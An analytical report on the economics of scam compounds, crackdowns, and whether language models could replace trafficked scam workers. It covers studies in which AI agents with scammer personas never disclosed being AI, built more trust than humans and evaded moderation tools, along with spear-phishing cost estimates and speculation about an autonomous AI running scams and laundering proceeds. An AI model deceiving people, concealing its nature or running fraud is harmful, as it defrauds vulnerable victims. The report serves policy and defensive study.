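The workforce figure comes from OHCHR's first study of the compounds, in August 2023. Scoop reported at the time that, according to OHCHR's sources, operators might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out scams. OHCHR said the scale was difficult to estimate, and the total excludes Laos, Thailand and the Philippines. It is also unclear whom the figure covers, since Jacobin's *The Online Scam Industry Is Capitalism Built on Slave Labor* (2025) applies it to everyone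 working in the compounds, including people in service jobs and sex work.

More recent counts are higher. OHCHR now puts the workforce at 300,000 or more, but it relies partly on USIP's work from 2024, so the increase does not show that the industry has grown since then. *Southeast Asia scam centers swindle billions*, from USAGM, the American government's international broadcaster, reports USIP's estimates that 305,000 scammers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos take $39 billion a year and that 500,000 worldwide take $63.9 billion.

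Both pairs of USIP's numbers work out at about $128,000 per worker. Two separate measurements would be unlikely to give the same ratio, so USIP probably multiplied each headcount by one assumed amount. If it did, the closeness of its ratio to the $126,000 figure is not evidence of what workers really bring in.

The traced flow is also uncertain. In Protos' *Blockchain forensics expert has doubts over $75B ‘pig butchering’ report*, the blockchain investigator Taylor Monahan objects that an earlier version of the study counted some money twice and inflated the total by "a few orders of magnitude". An error that large is implausible, because dividing $75 billion by even 100 leaves $750 million over several years, but USIP estimates that Americans alone lost $3.5 billion to the syndicates in 2023. Smaller double counting could still make the $126,000 figure too high. The traced flow also leaves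 out money that victims sent by bank transfer, which would make the figure too low.

The result changes considerably with the figures chosen. The last row uses an estimate by the New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank.

| Takings per year | Workforce | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|
| $27.8 billion (Griffin and Mei) | 220,000 | $126,000 |
| $27.8 billion (Griffin and Mei) | 300,000 | $93,000 |
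| $27.8 billion (Griffin and Mei) | 500,000 | $56,000 |
| Just under $40 billion (UNODC) | 300,000 | Up to $133,000 |
| $50 billion to $75 billion (New Lines Institute) | 300,000 | $167,000 to $250,000 |

The first row combines money from around the world with workers in only two countries, so it probably overstates the average for that flow. As a rough check, the Bangladeshi man's contract set a quota of $200,000 in 18 months, or about $133,000 a year, though most workers probably bring in less than their quotas. About $100,000 a year is a reasonable central guess, but the true average could be half or twice that. All the headcounts predate Cambodia's crackdown of January 2026, when many operations shut down, according to *Southeast Asia's whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026).

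### What an AI would save by replacing the workers

A company that replaced a worker with software would save only the cost of that worker, which is far less than the revenue per worker. That revenue also depends on the senior staff who extract the money, the fake platform, the launderers and the protection.

If the Myanmar division took in $126,000 for each of its 300 staff, its revenue would be $37.8 million a year. At the reported wages and Cambodian resale prices, a worker costs between $4,600 and $23,400 in the first year, before food and lodging. Replacing all 261 people in the first two stages would therefore save between $1.2 million and $6.1 million, or 3 to 16 per cent of revenue. If revenue per worker were $56,000, the lowest figure in the table, the same saving would be 7 to 36 per cent of revenue.

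Resale prices support the same conclusion. If one more worker added $126,000 a year, a company should be willing to pay much more than $15,000 for that worker. But it doesn't have to as long as recruiters can supply someone else for less. Prices rise when workers are scarce, and the risk of an escape or a raid limits what a buyer will pay. A resale price therefore mostly reflects the cost of finding a replacement, and software that did the same job would have to compete with that cost.

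Replacing workers with software would save more than their wages, because software needs no dormitories, guards or recruiters, and the police would have no building to raid. These other savings could exceed the wage bill. Even so, insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour still cost less than access to AI models, though falling model prices may since have reversed this. An AI working on its own would avoid the costs of a compound, but to earn anything like $126,000 for each worker it replaced, it would also have to find the victims, extract the money and get it laundered.

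## Protection, crackdowns and relocation of scam compounds

A large scam compound is hard to hide because it houses hundreds or thousands of people, uses a great deal of electricity and has guards at the gate. It lasts only where those who could close it choose not to. In Cambodia these are officials, and along Myanmar's border with Thailand they are mostly the armed groups that control the territory.

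### What protectors provide and what they charge

Protectors provide land, or leave operators alone on land they have rented, and let power and internet lines reach it. Operators who lose their lines can switch to satellite internet. In a story carried by WHIO on UNODC's July 2026 report, the Associated Press notes that satellite links let compounds work in places that are remote or closely watched. Bribed police may stay away or warn managers of a raid, which gives the managers time to move workers, phones and computers.

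The known prices of protection are low relative to takings. At the rough average of $100,000 a year per worker, a company of 300 people takes in $30 million a year. A survivor reported a monthly bribe of $30,000 in O'Smach, Cambodia, which would be 1.2 per cent of that company's takings. In Shwe Kokko, Myanmar, the armed group's tax of $248 per worker would be about 3 per cent even if the group collected it every month. The true price is probably higher, because operators may also pay protectors through inflated rents or shares in the business. Protectors can also raise their price later or withdraw their protection, since operators cannot move their buildings.

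### The rise and fall of the Prince Group

The best-documented case of alleged high-level protection is the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that Chen Zhi founded in about 2015. According to Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, Chen made his fortune in illegal gaming, property and banking and later moved into fraud. The Nation (2026), a Thai newspaper, calls the group one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates and says Chen built a public image through business and philanthropy. A photograph in Khaosod English's *Prince Group Chairman Chen Zhi Arrested and Deported to China* (2026) shows Hun Sen, then prime minister, meeting a delegation of investors that included Chen in April 2022.

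In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen, the chairman of Prince Group, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, prosecutors allege that he and his executives bribed officials and used political influence in several countries to keep the police away. They also say he kept ledgers showing which scams ran in which rooms, and documents on "phone farms" with thousands of phones and millions of numbers. The group says Chen is innocent, and no American court has tried him.

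Prosecutors also asked a court to order the forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which the United States already held. They say the group used stolen money to fund bitcoin mining, which produced new coins with no visible link to victims. Chen allegedly boasted that the mining profit was considerable "because there is no cost".

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found weaknesses in this account. An unknown hacker reportedly stole the coins in 2020, and they then lay untouched until mid-2024. Some of the frauds that prosecutors describe in most detail took place in 2021 and 2022, too late for their proceeds to have paid for the coins. The Justice Department has not explained how it obtained the coins, and a Chinese agency has suggested that the US government was the hacker. At least two photographs in the indictment appear to be unrelated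 to the group. These problems weaken the link between the coins and particular victims, but they do not clear Chen of running scams.

The $15 billion is also a poor measure of what the group earned. Bitcoin traded below $30,000 throughout 2020, so the coins were worth less than $4 billion when the hacker took them. The rest came from the later rise in bitcoin's price.

According to prosecutors, Chen kept the coins in wallets that no exchange controlled and held the keys himself. An exchange could not freeze the money of an AI that stored it this way, but a thief or a government that got the keys could still take it.

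Despite Chen's standing in Cambodia, the country sent him and two other men to China on 6 January 2026, less than three months after the American charges. China had requested the arrests, according to the Cambodian state news agency AKP (*Founder and Chairman of Prince Group Arrested*, 2026), and the handover followed months of international pressure (Bahgat, *Cambodia extradites suspected crypto scam boss to China*, 2026). Cambodia also revoked Chen's citizenship. It liquidated the group's bank (Asia Sentinel, *Chen Zhi Extradition Removes a Thorn in Beijing’s Flesh*), and by October its courts had frozen nearly $1 billion more in assets, including casinos linked to scams (Halvorsen, *Cambodia Freezes Nearly $1B in Prince Group Assets*, 2026).

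### Tai Chang on the Myanmar border

Cambodia has a central government that other countries can press to act. In Myanmar, an armed group called the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA) controls the land where the Tai Chang compound stands, at Kyaukhat. Syndicates often bring trafficked workers to Myanmar's compounds through Thailand, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing.

A multinational crackdown had already reached this border in February 2025, and Fox News shows freed workers stranded afterward at KK Park, a compound near Myawaddy. The United States acted against Tai Chang mostly from a distance. In November 2025 the Scam Center Strike Force, a team of American prosecutors and agents, seized websites that the compound used, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on the DKBA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The team later seized another fake investment site.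 Fox News reports that the FBI also gave the locations of satellite terminals to Starlink, which suspended more than 7,000 of them across Myanmar. By May 2026 the FBI had seized $30 million connected to Tai Chang and other compounds.

These measures probably did limited damage. A copy of a fake trading site costs little more than $200, so operators can replace any they lose. The $30 million is about what 300 workers bring in over a year, and several compounds shared the loss. Sanctions matter little to an armed group that can collect its income locally. Losing the satellite terminals was probably worse, because workers cannot reach victims without a connection. The FBI's San Diego office was still investigating Tai Chang in spring 2026, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*.

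### The American campaign of 2026

On 6 March 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing a government-wide crackdown on cybercrime and fraud. According to *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims ‘rescued’* (Martin, 2026), the order emphasises police coordination, diplomacy and compensation for victims, and places no new direct obligations on technology platforms.

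The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that prosecutors had acted in more than 400 cases against more than 800 defendants since the order. The count includes verdicts and sentences as well as new charges, so some cases probably began before March.

Many of the cases also have nothing to do with compounds. *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026) describes prisoners in Georgia who allegedly used smuggled phones to demand fines for missed jury duty, and a broker in Mexico who sold lists of elderly Americans to scammers. Thirty defendants were extradited to the United States. Even if all 800 had worked in compounds, they would be less than 0.3 per cent of the compounds' workforce, which OHCHR estimates at 300,000 or more.

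Operation Blackout, the FBI's part of the campaign, targets the compounds themselves. By late November the FBI said it had seized nearly $17 billion, dismantled more than 29 compounds and helped more than 2,200 trafficked workers return home. One of its larger actions was in Dubai, where police arrested at least 276 people at nine compounds. According to Fox News, each compound took in about $6 million a year. The nine together took in about $54 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025.

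### How much of the $17 billion is Prince Group bitcoin

The Prince Group's bitcoin almost certainly makes up most of the money that Operation Blackout has seized. In May, Fox News reported the FBI's total as $8 billion and valued the Prince Group's bitcoin alone at more than $8 billion. *Inside Operation Blackout* (DiMella, 2026) puts the total at roughly $17 billion by 30 September.

The other seizures officials have named are far too small to explain the increase. They include $30 million from Tai Chang and other compounds, $52 million from a criminal marketplace and about $402 million that the Strike Force had seized by November 2025. The most likely explanation is that the FBI went back to valuing the Prince coins at the $15 billion they were worth in October 2025, instead of at their current price. If so, the coins make up about 88 per cent of the total, and all the other seizures come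 to about $2 billion. At $80,000 per bitcoin, roughly the price in autumn 2026, the coins were worth about $10 billion and the total about $12 billion.

The United States already held these coins five months before the executive order, so their seizure was not a result of the 2026 campaign. Victims have not recovered them. IANS's *FBI chief Kash Patel says $17 bn seized as US widens war* (2026) reports that the FBI director called the seized funds "money we got back", but ICIJ found that the Justice Department had quickly rejected many victims' claims to the bitcoin.

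The remaining $2 billion is still significant. It is about 5 per cent of the $40 billion that UNODC estimated scam centres make in a year, though the FBI collected it over more than one year and some of it may have come from other kinds of fraud.

### Where the operations went

UNODC's researchers think that crackdowns have mainly caused displacement, in which criminal activity moves to another place, method or target. Seong Jae Shin, an analyst at the agency, said of the raided centres, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." He said some operators had moved into villas and other properties, where the Cambodian authorities would find them much harder to catch, and others had left for different parts of the world. JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* says that syndicates have opened smaller sites in Poipet and Sihanoukville in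 Cambodia.

In November 2026, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, similarly warned against treating the decline in large compounds as a decline in the networks or their money. It found operations in apartments, hotels and leased office floors, some of them disguised as outsourcing or marketing firms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Scam Networks Shift To Smaller Operations* (2026). A villa with 20 workers attracts less attention than a walled town and may need less protection. But its operators lose the savings of a large site, where many companies share guards, kitchens and technical staff.

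The evidence that compounds have moved to Africa is weaker. In October 2026 police in Ghana raided a compound outside Accra, arrested 19 people and identified 117 suspected trafficking victims. Nigerian police made nine more arrests in the same operation. Officials identified $11 million that they might be able to freeze. Eight days after officials announced the operation, Patel told a White House meeting that syndicates had "moved to Africa" and that police in Ghana and Nigeria had arrested 300 people and seized $15 million. His arrest figure is more than ten times the total Martin reports from the official announcement.

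The raids show that trafficked workers also run scams from compounds in West Africa, but not that the operators came from Southeast Asia. The victims in Ghana were waiting to go home to Nigeria, and West African criminals could have copied the business without any Asian syndicate moving there. Dubai is a better example of relocation because the FBI links the compounds there to organised crime groups from Asia, though it is unclear whether those groups moved there to escape a crackdown.

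### Has enforcement limited the losses?

The available measures of losses all rose after the crackdowns of early 2025. Losses should have levelled off if enforcement had capped the industry, and kept rising at about the same rate if it had only moved the industry elsewhere.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI | $5.8 billion in 2024 | $7.2 billion in 2025 |
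| All losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion in 2024 | $20.9 billion in 2025 |
| UNODC's estimate for Asia and the Pacific | $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023 | $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025 |

The UNODC comparison is the least reliable, because a change of method may explain part of the rise, but reports from American banks also suggest an increase. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, counted $12.7 billion in suspected scam-centre activity between September 2023 and December 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026) notes that the activity grew significantly over that period.

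Total losses reported to the FBI rose by about 33 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2025, but the dollar increase was slightly larger in 2025, at $4.3 billion compared with $4.1 billion. The crackdowns of early 2025 did not stop losses from growing, although they might have grown faster without the crackdowns.

These figures cannot show the effect of the much larger crackdowns that followed. Prosecutors charged Chen in October 2025, Cambodia's own crackdown came in January 2026, and the executive order came in March. Loss figures for the whole of 2026 do not exist yet. UNODC and FATF have observed where the operations went but have not measured how much money they now take.

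Even the 2026 figures may show little effect from the American part of the campaign. The 29 dismantled compounds equal about 6 per cent of the 500 suspected sites that Gressel and colleagues identified in Southeast Asia. If each one lost two months of work before its operators reopened elsewhere, the industry would lose about 1 per cent of its yearly takings, which growth of 26 per cent would easily hide. Cambodia's crackdown closed many more sites, so its effect is more likely to show up in the data.

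Enforcement could also reduce operators' usable income without reducing what victims lose. Operators who flee a raid lose buildings, equipment, some of their workers and weeks of conversations with targets. The evidence up to 2025 suggests that enforcement moved scam operations rather than limiting victims' losses, but it does not show that moving was cheap for the operators.

### Measures that depend on a fixed site

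Some of these measures would have no effect on an operation without premises, such as an AI running scams from rented servers.

| Measure | Effect on an operation without premises |
|---|---|
| Raiding and demolishing compounds | None |
| Pressing landlords, officials and armed groups to withdraw protection | None |
| Freeing trafficked workers | None if software does the work |
| Suspending satellite terminals | Little, because servers can run wherever there is an ordinary connection |
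| Arresting leaders and launderers | Limited to any human accomplices |
| Seizing fake trading sites and removing accounts | As strong as against a compound, but replacements are cheap |
| Seizing cryptocurrency and shutting down laundering services | As strong as against a compound |
| Warning victims | As strong as against a compound |

The FBI's warnings to victims may have done more to reduce losses than its raids. The bureau estimates that it prevented more than $690 million in losses by warning over 11,000 Americans. In May it had reported prevented losses of $562 million for 8,935 people. Both figures come to about $63,000 per person, so the FBI may be multiplying the number of people by an assumed average. If the estimate is roughly right, the warnings prevented losses almost 13 times as large as what the nine Dubai compounds took in a year. The warnings work wherever the scammer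 is, because they reduce the share of people who pay.

FATF also advises countries to shift their focus from physical compounds to the leaders, recruiters and others who support them. *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* (Muncaster, 2026) lists this first among FATF's six principles. FATF also recommends disrupting the services that scammers use and having banks, telephone companies and technology firms share information. It urges countries to act quickly across borders, because the first 24 to 72 hours after a scam are critical for freezing the money. An AI's victims would face the same deadline, and an AI that moved money faster than human launderers could leave banks even less time.

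## Romance scams run with language models: is labour the limit, or the supply of victims?

Romance-baiting takes weeks of conversation with each target, and most targets never pay. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also hold these conversations. Using one would greatly increase scammers' takings if they now lack the labour to talk to everyone who might pay. If they already reach most of those people, it would mainly cut their costs.

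### Herley's model of who is worth approaching

Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) treats the choice of targets as a sorting problem. In a population of N people, a share d, the victim density, would pay if a scammer approached them. Approaching one of these people brings a net gain of G, and approaching anyone else loses C, mostly the cost of the time spent talking. The scammer can't see who would pay, but can score people on clues such as where they live and work, and approach everyone who scores above a cut-off.

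Let t be the share of potential victims who score above the cut-off, and f the share of everyone else who do. The expected profit is

profit = N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

Lowering the cut-off raises both t and f. A graph of t against f rises steeply at first, because the highest scorers are the best prospects, and flattens as the scammer reaches people who look like everyone else. It pays to keep going until the gain from the next few victims, d × G × (the rise in t), only just covers the cost of the next few failures, (1 − d) × C × (the rise in f). At that point the slope of the curve is

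slope = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G)

When the required slope is high, the scammer does best to stop early and approach only the people most likely to be victims. With a victim density of 1 in 100,000, a gain of $2,000 and a cost of $20, the required slope is 99,999 × 0.01, or about 1,000. If the cost falls to 2 cents, the slope falls to about 1.

The number of victims at each slope depends on how well the scores separate potential victims from other people. In Herley's main example, a randomly chosen potential victim scores higher than a randomly chosen other person 90 per cent of the time. The results below apply his curve to 200 million people, 2,000 of whom would pay.

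| Cost of a wasted approach | Required slope | Potential victims approached | Wasted approaches | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1,000 | 4 (0.19%) | 240 | $3,000 |
| $2 | 100 | 104 (5.2%) | 58,000 | $90,000 |
| 22 cents | 11 | 680 (34%) | 2.6 million | $790,000 |
| 2 cents | 1 | 1,636 (82%) | 36 million | $2.5 million |

Cutting the cost of conversation from $20 to 2 cents multiplies the number of victims by about 400, because the scammer can now afford 36 million failures. But only 2,000 people would ever pay, and they have no more money than before. Even if conversation were free, the scammer could add only the remaining 364 victims, for a total income of at most $4 million (2,000 × $2,000).

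The model also explains why scammers say they are from Nigeria, which is the question in the paper's title. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 per cent named other West African countries. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but answering a reply takes work. Herley argues that the absurd story helps the scammer by putting off people who would reply and then back out. A scammer who can answer a reply for 2 cents loses little when people back out, so he can use a more believable story.

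Cheap conversation also helps a newcomer with little money. Herley gives the example of a scammer who has $10,000, spends $20 on each approach and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. The scammer can afford 500 approaches and has a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before the first victim pays. At 2 cents each, those 500 approaches would cost $10.

Scoring targets accurately can partly replace cheap labour. A scammer who could tell potential victims from everyone else 99 per cent of the time could still approach 32 per cent of those victims at a cost of $20 per approach. Herley doubts that scammers can reach this accuracy when victims are rare, because they would first need to find many victims to learn what victims look like. A scammer able to make millions of failed attempts would collect those examples much faster.

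### The case that labour is the limit

Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that scammers get enough replies but lack the labour to turn them into payments. They write that a single scammer with a laptop and a language model could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, in any language.

They also expect more people to fall for these scams, because a subtle and flexible scammer can fool people who would dismiss a Nigerian prince email. That would raise d, which is a separate effect from lowering C by running more conversations. If better persuasion made 5,000 people in the example willing to pay instead of 2,000, then at 2 cents per approach the scammer would find about 4,600 victims instead of 1,636. AI could therefore increase the number of victims, but only if it persuades better than people do or reaches people whom scammers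 could not talk to before.

Translation software already increases the supply of potential victims. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for the American research group C4ADS, examined software used in scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program, KT Smart Translation, translates chats in over 100 languages and includes a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that helps a worker pose as someone in a technical profession.

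### How scam companies use AI

Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI between late 2024 and 2025. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 said they reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models because they feared Chinese government surveillance. Workers pasted text into ChatGPT to polish their drafts, translate messages or write a reply based on the conversation with the victim so far.

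Further automation was less common. Fewer than 35 per cent of the insiders described trials in which a model wrote varied opening messages or helped one worker answer several targets at once. None reported a model that built trust on its own from start to finish or ran a whole scam.

By 2026 at least one worker was chatting with far more people. Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He used AI-based software to chat with more than 100 people on a typical shift, and had four days to make each one fall in love. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. Most of them can have received only a few messages, because courting 100 people at a time for four days each would let him reach only about 750 a month.

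Model providers' safeguards don't seem to restrict romance scams much. Gressel and colleagues gave three leading models a scammer's persona and asked them in five ways whether they were AI, 20 times each. None ever disclosed that it was. Three moderation tools also failed to correctly flag any of 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, because the early stages of the scam read like friendly chat.

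### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers did not know that one was an AI. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

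Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. The agent waited before replying, made small typing errors, summarised each day's chat to refer to later, and sent a message if the volunteer went quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Volunteers then filled in standard questionnaires about trust. They trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007; chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 1,000). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, but on two scales, including the one for how reliable the partner seemed, it was too small to rule out chance. Volunteers also sent the AI partner most of their messages.

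The AI partner persuaded 46 per cent of volunteers (about 10 people) to install its app, compared with 18 per cent (about 4) for the human partner. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value for it. Because every volunteer received both requests, the right test compares the number who installed only the AI's app with the number who installed only the human's. The p-value is 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, 0.07 if three of them did, and 0.18 if none did. Only the first of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

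The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the AI partner recommended a productivity app that it had claimed two days earlier to be helping a friend improve. Some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful or wanted to do the AI partner a favour.

The human partners were university employees with six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and may face a beating if they fail, so the trial does not show that AI outperforms them. Newer models, though, may well do better than the two in the trial.

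Installing a free app is also very different from sending someone your savings. The volunteers had little reason to suspect a trick, because both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. They had agreed to chat every day, while a real target can stop replying.

The trial is good evidence that a model can keep up a friendly relationship for a week without most people noticing, but weak evidence that it would get more money out of them. Even if the whole difference carried over to payments, income would rise by a factor of about 2.5, far less than the effect of cheap conversation in Herley's example.

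### Does trafficked labour still cost less?

Insiders saw the low cost of trafficked labour as the main barrier to further automation. Evidence from researchers who used AI to talk to scammers suggests that models are now cheaper than this labour for text conversations.

Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, built Chatterbox, a system that poses as a scam victim. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, it held conversations with 568 scammer accounts. Excluding the shortest, these averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest had 487. The language model cost $72.61 a month, or about 21 cents per scammer over the seven weeks, close to the 22-cent row in the table. Real scams last longer and would cost more, perhaps a few dollars each.

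If all 568 conversations lasted the average time, Chatterbox was running about 90 at once, roughly as many as Koorimannil handled on a shift. A worker like him costs at least $380 a month in the first year, at reported wages and resale prices. But the model's $73 doesn't include the phones, SIM cards and internet connections that appeared to come from private homes, or the staff Chatterbox needed to approve selfies and regularly check conversations. A scam company could probably manage with less checking.

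Romance scams still use human labour, though. According to the Associated Press, satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025, which suggests that the companies building them still need workers. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) reports that compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos were advertising for "AI models", who are people hired to make about 100 live video calls a day.

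Senior staff still seem to handle extraction, as they did in the insiders' accounts. Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, told Fortune in November 2025 that AI was already writing and sending the first messages in some centres and might eventually take over the later steps. Because she worked with Gressel, this is not independent confirmation. In June 2026, the Associated Press reported that security experts feared fully automated scams would soon become common.

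Companies have little reason to automate extraction, even if the earlier chat is cheap, because a mistake at that stage can lose a victim who might have paid tens of thousands of dollars. If AI brings in ten times as many trusting targets, the 13 per cent of staff who handle extraction and management become the bottleneck until a model can do their work as well as they do.

### Rival scammers and wary targets

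Chatterbox's records suggest that many scammers already target the same easily reached people. Its 37 invented personas were active on Truth Social and Bluesky but never contacted anyone first. In seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted them, or about 128 per persona. This overstates the number of rivals, because one gang can run many accounts and the personas' profiles might attract scammers. But even a tenth as many, about 13, would be a lot of competition for one person's savings.

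Scammers also spend effort on avoiding each other. Spokoyny and colleagues found some using the word "alaye", which Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time. Di Girolamo cites a 2024 advertisement for a programmer to build SCRM Champion, scam software designed to let users check whether others in their network had already talked to a target. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that syndicates have increasingly moved from Chinese targets to Western ones. Chinese targets may have become scarce or wary, but pressure from the Chinese police could also explain the move.

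Spokoyny and colleagues write that people's wariness helped push some scammers from quick mass scams towards courtships lasting weeks. More AI scams would probably make people warier still. When Gressel and colleagues told the 22 volunteers that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 correctly picked which one. The researchers believe the volunteers saw the signs only in hindsight, but the result suggests that people who expect AI could learn to spot it.

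In Herley's model, when the number of potential victims falls, the number a scammer finds falls faster. Suppose rival scammers and public wariness reduce the 2,000 potential victims in the example to 200. At 2 cents per approach, the required slope rises to 10 and the scammer finds about 72 victims instead of 1,636. Cutting the cost by another factor of ten, to a fifth of a cent, would raise that number only to 164.

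Herley suggested using this weakness against scammers by planting decoys that look like good prospects but never pay. When each wasted approach costs $20, fewer than 150 convincing decoys would wipe out the $3,000 profit in the table. At 2 cents, it would take more than 120 million. Chatterbox shows that defenders can now run decoys cheaply too, but with automation each decoy costs the scammer far less.

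### The cost of reaching people

A scammer also needs accounts that strangers will answer, and AI does not make those much cheaper. If Koorimannil used 50 profiles in the month and his bosses bought identity documents for each at $70 to $100, the profiles cost $3,500 to $5,000, or 7 to 10 cents per target. His labour cost 1 to 4 cents per target, so replacing him with software would have removed the smaller expense.

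Platforms also keep closing scammers' accounts. Over four days in May 2026, the Scam Center Strike Force worked with Meta, Google and other companies to disrupt more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, according to the Associated Press. The scammer accounts that Chatterbox talked to had a median age of 60 days, which suggests scammers replace them often.

Eric Davis, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told the Pulitzer Center that the aim should be to create enough friction to make the business unprofitable. In Herley's model, if account checks and closures raised the cost of each approach from 2 cents to $1.02, the required slope would rise from 1 to 51, and the number of victims would fall from 1,636 to about 200. The extra dollar would have the same effect on an AI as on a human scammer.

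### Which limit applies at which scale

A density of 1 victim in 100,000 people is plausible for an absurd email, but romance scams have far more victims and much larger losses per victim. Americans filed over 70,000 reports of romance scams with the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 and lost $1.47 billion, according to ICIJ (2026). That is about one report for every 3,800 adults, with an average loss of about $21,000 per report.

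If the whole trade is treated as one scammer, with a gain of $20,000 and a cost of $20 per courtship, the required slope is about 4. With the same 90 per cent accuracy, the scammer would already approach about 57 per cent of potential victims, so making conversation free could not double the number approached. At $2 per courtship, which is closer to what a worker like Koorimannil seems to cost, the share is above 90 per cent.

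These figures are rough. The estimated gain is too high because it ignores laundering and other costs, and correcting it would make labour matter more. The estimated density of victims is too low because it counts only people whom scammers found and who then reported the scam, and correcting that would make labour matter less. The calculation also ignores that better persuasion could make more people willing to pay.

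Labour still limits a single gang more than the supply of victims does. A company of 300 people takes in about $30 million a year, a tiny part of what victims lose worldwide, so it could grow many times over before running short of people to defraud. An AI starting with a few hundred conversations wouldn't run short either. Its first problems would be obtaining accounts, extracting the money and laundering it.

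Across the whole industry, the supply of victims is a tighter limit than labour. About 5,300 workers with Koorimannil's output could contact every American adult in a month. If all of the 300,000 or more people in the compounds worked at his pace, they would make 15 billion approaches a month, nearly twice the world's population. Holden Karnofsky's argument about AI earnings involves several hundred million copies of a model, and 300 million copies working at that pace would contact everyone on Earth more than twice an hour.

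Long before then, additional copies would mostly compete for the same savings. Scammers already keep going until a victim has little left, and Keith Custer, an FBI agent, told ICIJ that losses of more than a million dollars are not unusual. Even a more persuasive AI could therefore not take much more from the people scammers find now.

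## What has been measured of AI's effect on fraud since 2023

Evidence on how much AI has changed fraud comes from experiments, victims' complaints and blockchain payments. Experiments can isolate AI's effect, but so far they have measured clicks and opinions instead of money. Complaints and payments give amounts of money, but AI's contribution to those amounts is hard to separate from other factors.

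### The 2024 phishing trial

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited mostly around universities. The participants received $5 each and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25 and counted how many in each group clicked the link.

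| Email | How the researchers made it | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | Adapted an existing spam email until mail programs accepted it | 12% |
| Human experts | Wrote one email about research jobs for the whole group | 54% |
| Automated AI | Had AI look up each person online, then write and send a personal email | 54% |
| AI with human edits | Used the same system, but corrected its work where needed | 56% |

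The AI found accurate and useful information on 88 per cent of its targets and looked up the wrong person in 4 per cent of cases. It cost about 4 cents per email. The same work took the researchers about 34 minutes per person by hand. Studies from the year before had found that AI needed human help to match experts.

With groups this small, the AI's true click rate could be as much as 28 percentage points above or below the experts'. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for everyone while the AI tailored each email to its recipient. The AI's lead over ordinary spam is too large to be chance.

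The trial used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. But no model could double a click rate of 54 per cent, so further gains would have to come mainly from reaching more people or getting more money from those who click.

### What an automated email earns

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what such emails would earn a criminal. For the fully automated version, the calculation is

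revenue per email = share who click × share of clicks that pay × average payment

0.538 × 2.35% × $136 ≈ $1.72

Running the models and buying internet addresses to send from costs 5 cents per email, which leaves $1.67. The estimate also includes one minute of a person's time per email, worth 58 cents at the average American wage. Subtracting that leaves $1.09 for each minute of work, or about $66 an hour.

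Only the click rate comes from the trial, in which nobody paid anything. The $136 is an industry estimate, and the 2.35 per cent is the median "conversion rate" in legitimate marketing, meaning the share of people who go on to buy something or sign up. The operator loses $11 an hour at the lowest conversion rate that Heiding and colleagues considered, 0.6 per cent, and makes about $310 an hour at the highest, 7.9 per cent.

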